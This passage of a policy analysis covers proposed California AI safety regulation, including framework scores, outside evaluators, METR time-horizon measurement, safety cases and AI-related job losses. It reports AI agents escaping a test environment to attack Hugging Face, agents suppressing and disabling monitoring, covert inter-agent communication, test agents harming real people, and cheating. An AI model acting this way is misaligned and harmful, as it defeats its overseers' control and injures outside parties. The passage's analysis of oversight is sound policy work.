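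Senator Josh Becker's SB 27 is more ambitious. White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, reports that developers would publish monthly accounts of their models and of how they divide computing power between safety research and other development, and that independent evaluators would verify these accounts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses both bills but expects "very good objections" to parts of SB 27, which could limit how fast companies improve their models.

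Assigned evaluators are the most promising part of AB 1 because developers would no longer choose their own auditors. Letting companies choose their auditors was part of the problem in Gujarat.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who supports SB 27, told reporters that basic safety practices exist but that companies largely don't use them because they fear falling behind. If he is right, a scheme that makes developers copy one another could do a lot of good. Since he was campaigning for the bill, it helps to compare his claim with what reviewers have found in the companies' own plans.

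### Scores for the published frameworks

Stelling and colleagues (2025) searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies for precedents for the safety measures in a draft of the EU Code. For most of the measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. They noted that a matching passage didn't show legal compliance.

This is encouraging for anyone compiling a list of best practices, because it suggests that most entries wouldn't surprise the industry. But a relevant passage can be vague, and a company can write a good one without doing what it describes.

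SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The criteria were drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries and covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%.

SaferAI also calculated that a company would score 52% if, on each criterion, it adopted the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks. This is close to a direct estimate of what Oldham's standard could achieve on paper.

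Copying would help the weakest companies most. The company at 8% would gain 44 points, and the company at 35% would gain 17. Both would then score 52%, so even a company that copied everything would miss nearly half the marks. Hardly any company had set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, said at what point it would pause development, or looked systematically for unknown risks, so there is little or nothing to copy in those areas.

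The exact figures depend on SaferAI's choice of criteria. A critic could reasonably argue that methods from nuclear power or aviation don't suit a technology that changes every few months, so a low score partly reflects a poor fit. The missing pause thresholds are harder to dismiss, since many of these companies publicly warn that their technology could become catastrophically dangerous.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter limits on AI, publishes a broader review called the AI Safety Index. A panel of outside experts gives companies letter grades on 35 indicators, which cover frameworks, current harms, governance, openness and plans for controlling much more capable systems. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies (Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba) were in the D range. No company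 got higher than a D on preparation for systems that could threaten human survival.

SaferAI and the Institute agree that Anthropic and OpenAI lead and that neither is very good, but they disagree about the other companies. In July 2025, SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, at 22% to 20%, while the Institute gave Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D. The results differ partly because SaferAI scored only risk management, while the Institute also scored many other things. A commission would also have to choose how much to score, and under Oldham's scheme a company's launch date could have depended on that choice.

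### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Both sets of scores rest largely on what companies say in public. In October 2026, METR published a review of the argument in an Anthropic risk report, with access to material that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Anthropic argued in the report that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning its models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend.

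METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It described Anthropic's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

A regulator could easily misuse a finding like that. METR judged that Anthropic's models were probably not dangerous in July, which would seem to justify a certificate. But a certificate lasts a year, and the models' limited abilities become a weaker reason for comfort with every release. The review also gives a regulator little reason to certify Anthropic's ability to notice a serious problem.

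Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public report led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Reviewers who see only the public version could therefore score a company too generously, as could Illinois officials who read a redacted audit and don't ask for the rest. One case can't show how often this happens, but companies have an obvious reason to withhold unflattering examples.

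Anthropic also deserves some credit for letting an outside reviewer see unflattering evidence and publish a harsh verdict. A regulator can't take that openness for granted.

### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Five days before that review came out, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to that of its own employees. The company compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

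METR's role is only partly comparable to a bank examiner's. A bank examiner works for the government, and a bad finding can lead to an order like the one that restricted Wells Fargo. METR can publish a bad finding, but it can't make Anthropic act on it. Anthropic also chose METR and, because the arrangement is voluntary, could presumably choose another reviewer later.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. A month earlier, OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, one of whom attributes his dismissal to how he communicated with METR.

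| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Control over publication | No veto, narrow redactions | Redaction of confidential information, requests for delay |
| Who chose the evaluators | Anthropic | OpenAI |

METR's terms at Anthropic are stronger on paper, because an agreed scope can leave out what an evaluator ought to look at. The advantage of OpenAI's arrangement is that four organisations with different methods are less likely to all miss the same problem, and a company would find it harder to fall out with all of them at once.

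METR, a small organisation, now knows two leading developers well enough to compare them in a way that hardly anyone else can. A best-practice standard needs such comparisons. But a large share of the world's independent knowledge of frontier AI safety depends on METR staying competent and independent, and on developers continuing to let it in. AB 1 would help with access, since a developer couldn't simply turn away a reviewer invited by the state.

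### A sample list of best practices

A commission that wanted to publish a first list in December 2026 could start with the five practices below. Each is used by at least one developer, and the last column covers whether a smaller developer could do the same.

| Practice | Developer | Proof available | Could a smaller firm copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let an outsider examine the full risk report and publish criticism | Anthropic | METR's review, which is public and critical | Yes, if it can find a qualified reviewer |
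| Give resident evaluators employee-like access, with no veto over their reports | Anthropic | The published terms, with little time yet to test them | Partly, because few people can do the work |
| Use several evaluators with different methods | OpenAI | The announcement only | Probably only one or two evaluators |
| Let an outsider investigate a serious incident and publish the findings | OpenAI | METR's August report on the Hugging Face attack | Yes |
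| Filter out requests for help with chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic | Published test results | Yes, if it runs the model on its own computers |

The filter has the clearest evidence of success. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers attacked a version of its Claude model with 10,000 computer-generated prompts designed to get round its safeguards. The filter cut the share of attacks that worked from 86% to 4.4%. But in a public challenge soon afterwards, four people got past every level. The early version also raised computing costs by almost a quarter, which would be a noticeable expense for a small firm. And a developer that lets users download its model can't rely on a filter like this, because users can run the model without it.

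The incident investigation is useful and easy to copy. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Other developers can check their own systems for the same weakness. But a commission would have to be careful how it listed the practice, because OpenAI would be setting the standard for investigating an incident that better safeguards might have prevented. It would be odd if that helped it get certified.

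The evaluator arrangements are hard to copy. If five developers each wanted six resident evaluators, they would need 30 people who understand frontier models well, aren't employed by a developer and are willing to work inside one full time. A commission could list resident evaluators as a best practice for the largest companies and let smaller ones share a team.

Four of the five practices let outsiders look, and only the filter directly prevents harm. A list like this would give Cedar, the company with no tested way to shut down its model, plenty to do but wouldn't require it to test a shutdown. Developers may well run good shutdown drills in private, but a commission can't list practices it doesn't know about. It would have to use its power to demand information before its list could cover the most dangerous failures.

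Anthropic's risk report is the hardest case. If no other developer has published a better one, a commission could list it as the best demonstrated practice for assessing misalignment. Birch could then satisfy that part of the standard by copying the report's methods, even though METR would consider Birch's report far from adequate.

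## Measuring safety risks and loss of control

To judge a risk report on more than its writing, the commission would have to find out what the models can do. Oldham's text gives it some measurements to use until it writes its own definitions. One set is for identifying which systems are powerful enough for the law to cover, and the other is for identifying which changes count as a capability expansion and so require notice.

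| Measurement | Brings a system under the law | Makes a change an expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 50% more than the company's most capable system so far, whichever is lower |
| Professional exams | Passing scores in at least three of law, medicine, accounting, engineering and financial analysis | Not used |
| Running unattended | More than 48 hours on complex tasks | More than 24 hours without a human check-in |
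| Benchmarks (standard tests for AI) | Not used | A gain of 20% on any of four named tests |

Any one of these is enough. A company would also have had to give notice before adding more than five million Californian users within six months, or before entering a field such as medical diagnosis for the first time. An auditor could check both from the company's records without testing a model.

The first set would have expired 150 days after the Commission opened, even if the Commission had no replacement ready. Companies that had already registered would have remained subject to the law, but a new company might not have been. The second set had no expiry date.

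### Triggers that go off too often or never

A large developer would have set off the computing-power trigger almost constantly. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations or 50% more than the developer's best model took to train, whichever is lower. If that model took 4 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁶ rather than 6 × 10²⁶. A new model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, half as many as the old one, would therefore count as an expansion. Deploying such a system also counts, so even a minor update might require notice. The company could then rely on the exemption for changes that don't materially raise the risk, which it initially judges for itself.

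The five exams are a rough guide to which jobs AI might take over, but they are a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, since a harmless model could pass them all and a model that fails them could still be excellent at breaking into computers.

The benchmark trigger has the opposite problem to the one for computing power. It requires a 20% gain on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects), HumanEval (short programming problems), MATH (competition mathematics) or GSM8K (school word problems). Oldham didn't specify whether 20% meant a relative gain or percentage points. For a model that already scores 85%, neither is possible:

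- A relative gain of 20% would take it to 102% (85 × 1.2).
- A gain of 20 percentage points would take it to 105%.

The trigger stops working for scores above 83.3% under the first interpretation and above 80% under the second. Leading models had passed 85% on all four tests by the end of 2024, a year before Oldham filed the first draft, so the trigger could never have detected an improvement in those models.

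Under a more generous reading, a 20% cut in errors would be enough, which would take the same model from 85% to 88%. But this doesn't work near the top of the scale, where a single lucky answer could set off the trigger. A model that scores 98% on HumanEval's 164 problems gets about three wrong, so solving one more would cut its errors by a third.

Even a weak model could improve gradually without meeting the trigger. Three successive relative gains of 19% would raise its score from 50% to 84% without a 20% gain in any release. The text required the Commission to consider the cumulative effect of small changes when writing its permanent definition, but the interim definition doesn't account for it. The Commission could have named harder tests to replace the current ones, though it would have had to keep replacing them.

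### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, introduced the time horizon, a measure without a ceiling of 100%. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes humans.

METR pays skilled people to do a range of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then has the model attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The curve has roughly this form:

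p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, which had been doubling roughly every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the horizon had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks and was doubling about every 3.6 months.

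At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold during a one-year certificate, because 2^(12/3.6) is about 10. A developer certified when its best model had a 27-hour horizon could have a model with a 270-hour horizon, or nearly seven working weeks, by the time it applied for renewal. The horizon would grow by about 9% during a certified company's 14-day notice period and would roughly triple during the longest possible delay order. Oldham required a new version of the plan before each expansion, which helps, but the old certificate would have stayed valid without a new review.

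A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean the model can reliably do 27 hours of work. If β were 1, the model would have an 80% chance of success only on tasks of up to about 6.8 hours, and a 99% chance only on tasks of up to 16 minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one accurately would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

For an attack, however, a 50% success rate may be enough, since an attacker can try again. With five independent attempts at even odds, at least one would succeed about 97% of the time. METR's data suggest a lower figure, because luck explains only some of the failures. On tasks close to its horizon, the older model GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on that last group, five attempts at each task would complete about 66% of all these tasks.

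### Hours of work and hours of running

METR's hours measure how long a task takes a person, while those in Oldham's initiative measure how long a system runs without human involvement. METR notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent four times as fast would finish 27 hours of human work in under seven hours, well below the initiative's 24-hour trigger, but a simple agent that watches a website for price changes all weekend would reach it.

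The trigger also doesn't account for how many agents are running. A thousand agents could each work for ten hours, or 10,000 hours in total, without any of them exceeding the 24-hour limit. And because a human check-in appears to restart the clock, a company could stay under the limit by having an employee click "approve" once a day. A better rule would be based on what the agents can access, how many are running, and whether the person who approves their work has time to look at it.

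### How precise is a time horizon?

The time horizon's rate of growth is better established than its length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blog post, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. But a systematic error in the human task times, as large as the difference between one person and another, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be as short as 12 hours or as long as 62.

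The human times are uncertain because long tasks are expensive to time. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more and had estimated the rest (METR, 2026). In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a mistake in its statistical model had lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. By 8 May, just over three months after enlarging the set, METR was warning on its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

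METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the Commission had set a threshold at 24 hours, it couldn't have told whether this model was above or below it.

A tenfold increase in an AI system's time horizon doesn't always mean the same amount of progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A rule that required notice whenever the time horizon of a company's AI doubled would therefore treat some small steps as large ones.

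Progress on checkable tasks may also overstate progress elsewhere. The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. METR's November update included tasks that need more judgement, such as designing new tests for AI. METR's staff found none of the models' tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none of the six models Epoch AI tried on its own work met its standard for employees, even though two of them top its index of AI capabilities.

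In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at an 80% success rate, time horizon estimates that extend METR's trend are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI sees in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Those estimates come from a general capability index, not from METR's direct measurements, so the comparison doesn't show that METR measured badly, but it does suggest that a commission should ask developers for their internal figures.

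None of this would reassure a regulator worried about cyberattacks, because breaking into a computer is a checkable task. But the horizon measures only what a model can do, not whether it would do it without permission.

### Safety cases

British regulators of nuclear power and offshore oil ask operators for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The operator starts with one overall claim, breaks it into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. A reviewer can then see which claims have little or no evidence.

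Suppose Cedar wants to run a new coding agent inside the company and claims the agent won't do serious damage to anyone outside. Cedar could argue that the agent can't do such damage, that safeguards would stop it, or that it wouldn't try.

| Cedar's claim | Evidence offered | What a reviewer would check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't break out | It failed every time in tests | Did Cedar test this version, with good tools and enough time? Could the agent have been holding back? |
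| Safeguards would stop it | A sealed environment, and a monitor that caught 95% of staged attacks | Did the people staging the attacks know how the safeguards worked? Could one failure disable both? |
| It wouldn't try | No attempts in 1,000 test tasks | Did the tasks resemble real work? Could the agent tell that it was in a test? |

The first argument was also METR's main reason for agreeing that the risk from Anthropic's models was low in July, but it weakens as models become more capable.

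The second depends on the safeguards failing independently. If the sealed environment fails in 1% of attempts and the monitor misses 5%, an attack gets past both about once in 2,000 attempts. But if an agent that gets out of the environment can also switch off the monitor, an attack gets past both once in 100 attempts, or 20 times as often. This is a realistic worry. According to California's complaint, as described in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

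The third argument has a statistical limit. If an agent misbehaved in 0.3% of tasks, 1,000 tests would still have about a 5% chance of showing no misbehavior, so a clean result can't comfortably rule out that rate. At that rate, an agent that did 10,000 tasks a day would misbehave about 30 times a day. More tests could rule out lower rates, but only if the agent behaves the same way in tests as it does in actual use.

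METR has already tried part of this kind of review. When it assessed GPT-5 in 2025, it asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist", and the answers made it more confident that its test results weren't misleading. It also used AI to read GPT-5's written reasoning. This revealed many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). A commission could copy both steps, but the checklist depends on the developer's honesty, and reading a model's reasoning works only while that reasoning is visible and informative.

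### The limits of testing

In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). A monitor that caught 95% of staged attacks when a developer was certified in January might therefore catch fewer by December, even if nobody had changed the monitor. The January figure may also have been unreliable, because the limits of many monitoring methods are poorly understood (AISI, *Technical primer*, 2026).

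Testing can also cause the kind of harm it is meant to prevent. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from an isolated test environment, and that California alleges in its lawsuit that the attack was foreseeable.

Government testers have had the same problem. AISI disclosed in August that agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests had acted against real people, beyond the limits of their task. It paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests while it tightened internet access and set up live monitoring. On 1 October it said it could resume most of its evaluation work (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). If a commission's testers had to pause in the same way, the 45-day clock on an uncertified company's expansion would keep running,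 and the expansion could go ahead untested.

A time-horizon evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, so a certified company that gave 14 days' notice might launch before the result was ready. The testers would need access to the model well before the company filed its notice.

The results may also be too uncertain to serve as a legal trigger. Under the interim rules, enabling "any" recursive self-improvement counts as an expansion. In September, METR examined whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, and thought this unlikely but wasn't certain. METR (2026) disclosed that it relied partly on information from Anthropic and that Anthropic could review and edit the published text.

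METR had much better access for a broader study the following month. Newsroom America reports METR's finding that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. Oldham's text doesn't define recursive self-improvement, so it's unclear whether this would qualify. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. A commission with subpoena power could obtain the redacted material, but it would still have to interpret ambiguous evidence.

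### Which claims a commission could verify

A commission could already check much of a protection plan with ordinary inspection methods. The hardest claims to check are those about how a model will behave when no one is monitoring it.

| Claim in a plan | Can a commission verify it now? | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve engineers work full time on monitoring | Yes | Staff records and interviews |
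| Engineers test the shutdown procedure every month | Yes | Records and an unannounced drill |
| Only 40 people can copy the model | Mostly | Access logs and an attempt by a tester without permission |
| The company's incident reports are accurate | Mostly | System logs and the affected companies' records |
| The model can't carry out a certain kind of attack | Only provisionally | Repeated tests by outsiders on that version |
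| The model has no hidden tendency to misbehave | No | None reliable enough yet |

Incident reports are harder to check for completeness than for accuracy. According to California's complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI says it has published a detailed technical report, notified the organisations affected and engaged constructively with the Attorney General. A commission would need direct access to a developer's logs, because it couldn't tell from the developer's own list of incidents whether any were missing.

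A model that carries out an attack in a test has proved that it can, but a failed attempt may only mean that the testers used the wrong tools or gave up too soon. A commission should therefore tie any claim about a model's limits to a particular version and let the claim expire well before the year is up. The results of checks on staffing and procedures could reasonably stand for the certificate's full term, with a few surprise visits.

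Those checks can't establish that a model is free of hidden misbehavior. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. No developer has demonstrated a practice that provides this guarantee, so copying the best developer wouldn't solve the problem. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) reports that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that risks now appear earlier, while a model is still in development.

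A commission could instead ask each developer to assume its model might misbehave and show how much damage the model could do before someone stopped it. Cedar would have to list the systems its agent can reach and show in a drill that staff can cut off that access even if the agent has disabled the monitor.

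## Measuring job losses and assigning them to a developer

Job losses should be easier to measure than a model's hidden tendencies. Payroll records show when a worker leaves but rarely give the reason, and Oldham's text required the Commission to establish that reason before a developer owed anything.

### What the Commission would have to prove

The harm category covers displaced workers' lost income and benefits, the cost of moving to other work, and disruption to their communities. Before Oldham's Commission could order a remedy, it needed substantial evidence for four findings:

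1. Identifiable displacement has occurred in California or is reasonably certain to occur.
2. The displacement is attributable to the adoption of the developer's own systems, or of systems "substantially similar in capability".
3. The developer's contribution is not remote or speculative.
4. The remedy does not exceed the developer's proportionate share of the cause.

Substantial evidence is a fairly low standard, met by evidence that one reasonable person could accept even if another might not. The cap on the developer's share is harder to satisfy, because judges would have reviewed proportionality afresh.

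The wording about similar systems helps the Commission when an employer won't name its supplier. If a bank replaced its clerks with AI, the Commission could link the layoffs to Alder because Alder sells a comparable system. But comparable systems also make it hard to tell how much Alder contributed. If Alder had never existed, the bank might have bought the same service from Birch. Alder could therefore argue that the clerks would have lost their jobs anyway, and Birch could make the same argument if the Commission linked the layoffs to it.

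The California Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Doctors had prescribed the drug DES to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages, and some of their daughters later developed cancer. The daughters often couldn't find out which company had made the pills. The court allowed them to recover damages from each manufacturer according to its share of the market. The Commission could have borrowed that method, though AI systems differ from one another in a way that DES pills, all made to the same formula, did not.

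For job losses that hadn't happened yet, the Commission also needed substantial evidence of how employers were likely to use the technology and how that would affect workers. Payments would depend on actual outcomes, as with other harms, and if the forecast losses didn't appear within three years, the developer would receive a refund or credit. That protects developers from alarming forecasts that prove wrong, but the text has no provision for funding the refund if the money has already been spent on retraining.

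Job losses could also have triggered the Commission's emergency powers. Its permanent definition of catastrophic harm had to cover severe economic disruption, with indicators such as unemployment, and distinguish a sudden shock from a gradual transition. The interim definition left out economic harm.

### Payroll records and surveys

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that AI is reducing employment. It uses monthly records from ADP, a large American payroll company, and ranks occupations by their exposure to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed after generative AI became widespread. A November 2025 update put the fall at 16%. Employment of older workers in exposed occupations held up much better.

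The economists' method removes shocks that affect a whole company at once, such as a rise in interest rates that leads a bank to cut staff of every kind. It can't fully remove a shock that hit mainly the exposed jobs, such as a correction after companies hired too many young programmers during the pandemic. The result held when the economists left out technology firms, which makes the overhiring explanation less likely.

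*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours in Denmark. The study surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants and journalists, and linked their answers to official records of both outcomes. Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3% of their time, but their earnings and hours changed in much the same way as those of other workers. The data ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

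*Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Budget Lab at Yale, 2025) measured how quickly the mix of occupations across the whole American workforce changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix changed slightly faster than it did when the internet was spreading, but the shift had begun before ChatGPT, and the study found no discernible disruption from AI.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because a large effect on a small group can barely change an average. Suppose the most exposed occupations employ a fifth of all workers, and 8% of the people in them are aged 22 to 25. A 16% fall in that group's employment would reduce total employment in those occupations by about 1.3%, and employment in the whole economy by about 0.3%, which a measure of the whole workforce could easily miss.

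The studies also measure different outcomes. The Danish researchers compared people who used chatbots with people who didn't, which reveals little about people who were never hired. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, 2025) followed about 285,000 American firms. It found that junior employment fell at firms that adopted AI, mainly because they hired fewer juniors, and it found no surge in dismissals.

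Oldham's scheme covers "workers displaced by AI". Graduates who can't find a first job haven't been displaced, so they might have had no claim, even though the evidence of harm is strongest for them.

All these findings predate 2026. The Danish data end in 2024, when models could complete only much shorter tasks than they can now. The studies give good reason to doubt that early chatbots caused mass unemployment, but they are a poor guide to how AI agents are affecting jobs today.

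### Employers' own explanations

More recent figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs and counts the job cuts employers announce. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that employers cited AI for 142,393 American job cuts between January and November 2026, or 21% of the total. The count for the same months of 2025 was 54,694.

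The count can change abruptly. Bloomberg Government's *Statehouse AI Job-Loss Solutions Range From Punitive to Positive* (2025) reported that it had reached only about 17,000 for the year by the end of September 2025. It rose by more than 37,000 over the next two months, then by 142 in December. AI's abilities didn't rise and fall like that, so a few large announcements probably account for much of the pattern.

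Since 2025, New York has asked employers who file notices of mass layoffs to disclose whether AI or automation was a reason. Giella reports that no employer cited AI in the year after the change.

Companies have reasons both to understate and to overstate AI's role in job losses. Bloomberg Government describes employers who avoid blaming AI because they fear a public backlash, and executives who want to show shareholders that their spending on it is paying off. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 951* (2026) cites a survey of 1,000 American hiring managers in which 59% admitted emphasising AI when they explained layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders".

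A commission therefore couldn't treat 21% as AI's share of the losses. Some employers that cited AI would have cut the jobs anyway, and other employers replaced people with AI but called it restructuring. Challenger's count also covers announcements nationwide, but Oldham's test required identifiable displacement in California.

### Dividing up 10,000 lost jobs

Suppose California employers cut 10,000 jobs in occupations where AI is in wide use. The Commission's economists estimate that AI caused 30% of the losses, but they think any figure from 0% to 60% is plausible. Alder supplies 40% of the AI these employers use, and the Commission values the harm at $20,000 per displaced worker. Alder's bill is then:

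jobs lost × AI's share × Alder's share × cost per job

| | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of losses AI caused | 0% | 30% | 60% |
| Jobs lost to AI | 0 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Alder's 40% share | 0 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| Alder's bill | $0 | $24 million | $48 million |

Alder's lawyers would argue for the low estimate and a union's lawyers for the high one. The Commission could reasonably choose the middle, but a judge would make the final decision.

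The 40% figure is uncertain because a developer's share of AI use may differ from its share of the job losses. Suppose Alder is popular with programmers, but most of the lost jobs were in call centres, where it supplies only 10% of the AI. It would then be responsible for 300 lost jobs and owe $6 million. To find out, the Commission would need usage figures by occupation and employer. It could demand some of these from developers, but a developer may not know what its customers' staff are doing, especially if it sells through another software company.

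Even a perfect estimate wouldn't identify the 1,200 people. The Commission could use statistics to estimate that AI caused 3,000 of the losses, but not to determine which 3,000, so it might have to share Alder's $24 million among all 10,000 workers, giving each $2,400 instead of $20,000. Alternatively, it could put the money into a retraining fund open to everyone in the affected occupations.

Some of the harm would have no one to pay for it, because the scheme leaves out developers without substantial research operations in California and those that have released all their models for anyone to download. If such developers supplied 30% of the AI in the example, 900 of the 3,000 jobs would fall outside the scheme.

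The refund depends on the same uncertain estimate. Suppose Alder pays the $24 million in advance, and three years later the economists estimate that AI caused 10% of the losses instead of 30%. Alder's share falls to 400 jobs, or $8 million, and it should get $16 million back. But if the plausible range is still 0% to 60%, the economists haven't established that the 30% forecast was wrong.

The federal government has tried to assign causes to layoffs before. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for workers who lost jobs to foreign competition, Department of Labor investigators decided whether trade had "contributed importantly" to a layoff. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman 2018) relies on the fact that some investigators approved far more cases than others, so a worker's chances depended partly on who handled the case. That was tolerable when taxpayers paid for the benefits,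 but a developer billed $24 million would certainly challenge a decision that depended on which investigator made it.

### What employers must disclose

Employers know best why they cut particular jobs, and several states have started to ask them. The table shows the status of these efforts in early December 2026.

| Rule | What it requires of employers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Federal WARN Act | 60 days' notice of plant closings and mass layoffs, with no AI disclosure | In force |
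| New York's layoff notices | Disclosure of whether AI or automation led to the layoffs | In force since 2025 |
| Connecticut's AI law | Disclosure in layoff notices of links to AI or other technological change | In force since October 2026 |
| California's SB 951 | Details of the jobs and tasks that AI is replacing | Signed, not yet in force |
| New York's AI Labor Information Act | A yearly report on AI's effects on jobs | Passed by lawmakers, with the governor's decision due by the end of the year |

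SB 951 is one of four laws on AI at work that Newsom signed on 30 September. The others deal with surveillance and automated dismissals, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Under SB 951, when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part", the employer must report the number of jobs, the occupations, the tasks it is automating and the type of technology. The state will publish quarterly totals.

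The law sets no starting date, so under California's usual rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Giella gives July 2027, but may have confused it with the new law on automated dismissals, which starts on 1 July according to Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026).

An earlier version of SB 951 would have been much more useful to Oldham's Commission. In June the bill still required an employer to name the company that developed, sold or leased the AI. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), requires only the "category or type". A notice might therefore show that a customer-service chatbot replaced 200 people, but not whether Alder or Birch made it.

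The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) show that lawmakers also dropped a requirement to report when a company permanently stops hiring for an occupation because of AI. Instead, the state's employment department must report on AI and hiring by January 2028. Losing the requirement is significant, given the evidence that young workers are suffering mainly from reduced hiring.

Small job cuts will also go unreported. California's notice rules apply to workplaces with at least 75 employees and to layoffs of 50 or more people within 30 days. An employer could cut 49 jobs a month, almost 600 in a year, without filing a notice. The civil penalty for failing to give notice is at most $500 a day, though workers can also claim back pay.

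New York's bill would fill some of these gaps. It covers publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees, and calls for estimates of the jobs that AI eliminated, added or left unfilled, as MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* explains. The first reports would be due on 1 March 2027, but the governor could negotiate a later date, according to Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill*. The governor hadn't signed the bill by early September, when *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) reported that supporters were pressing for a quick decision.

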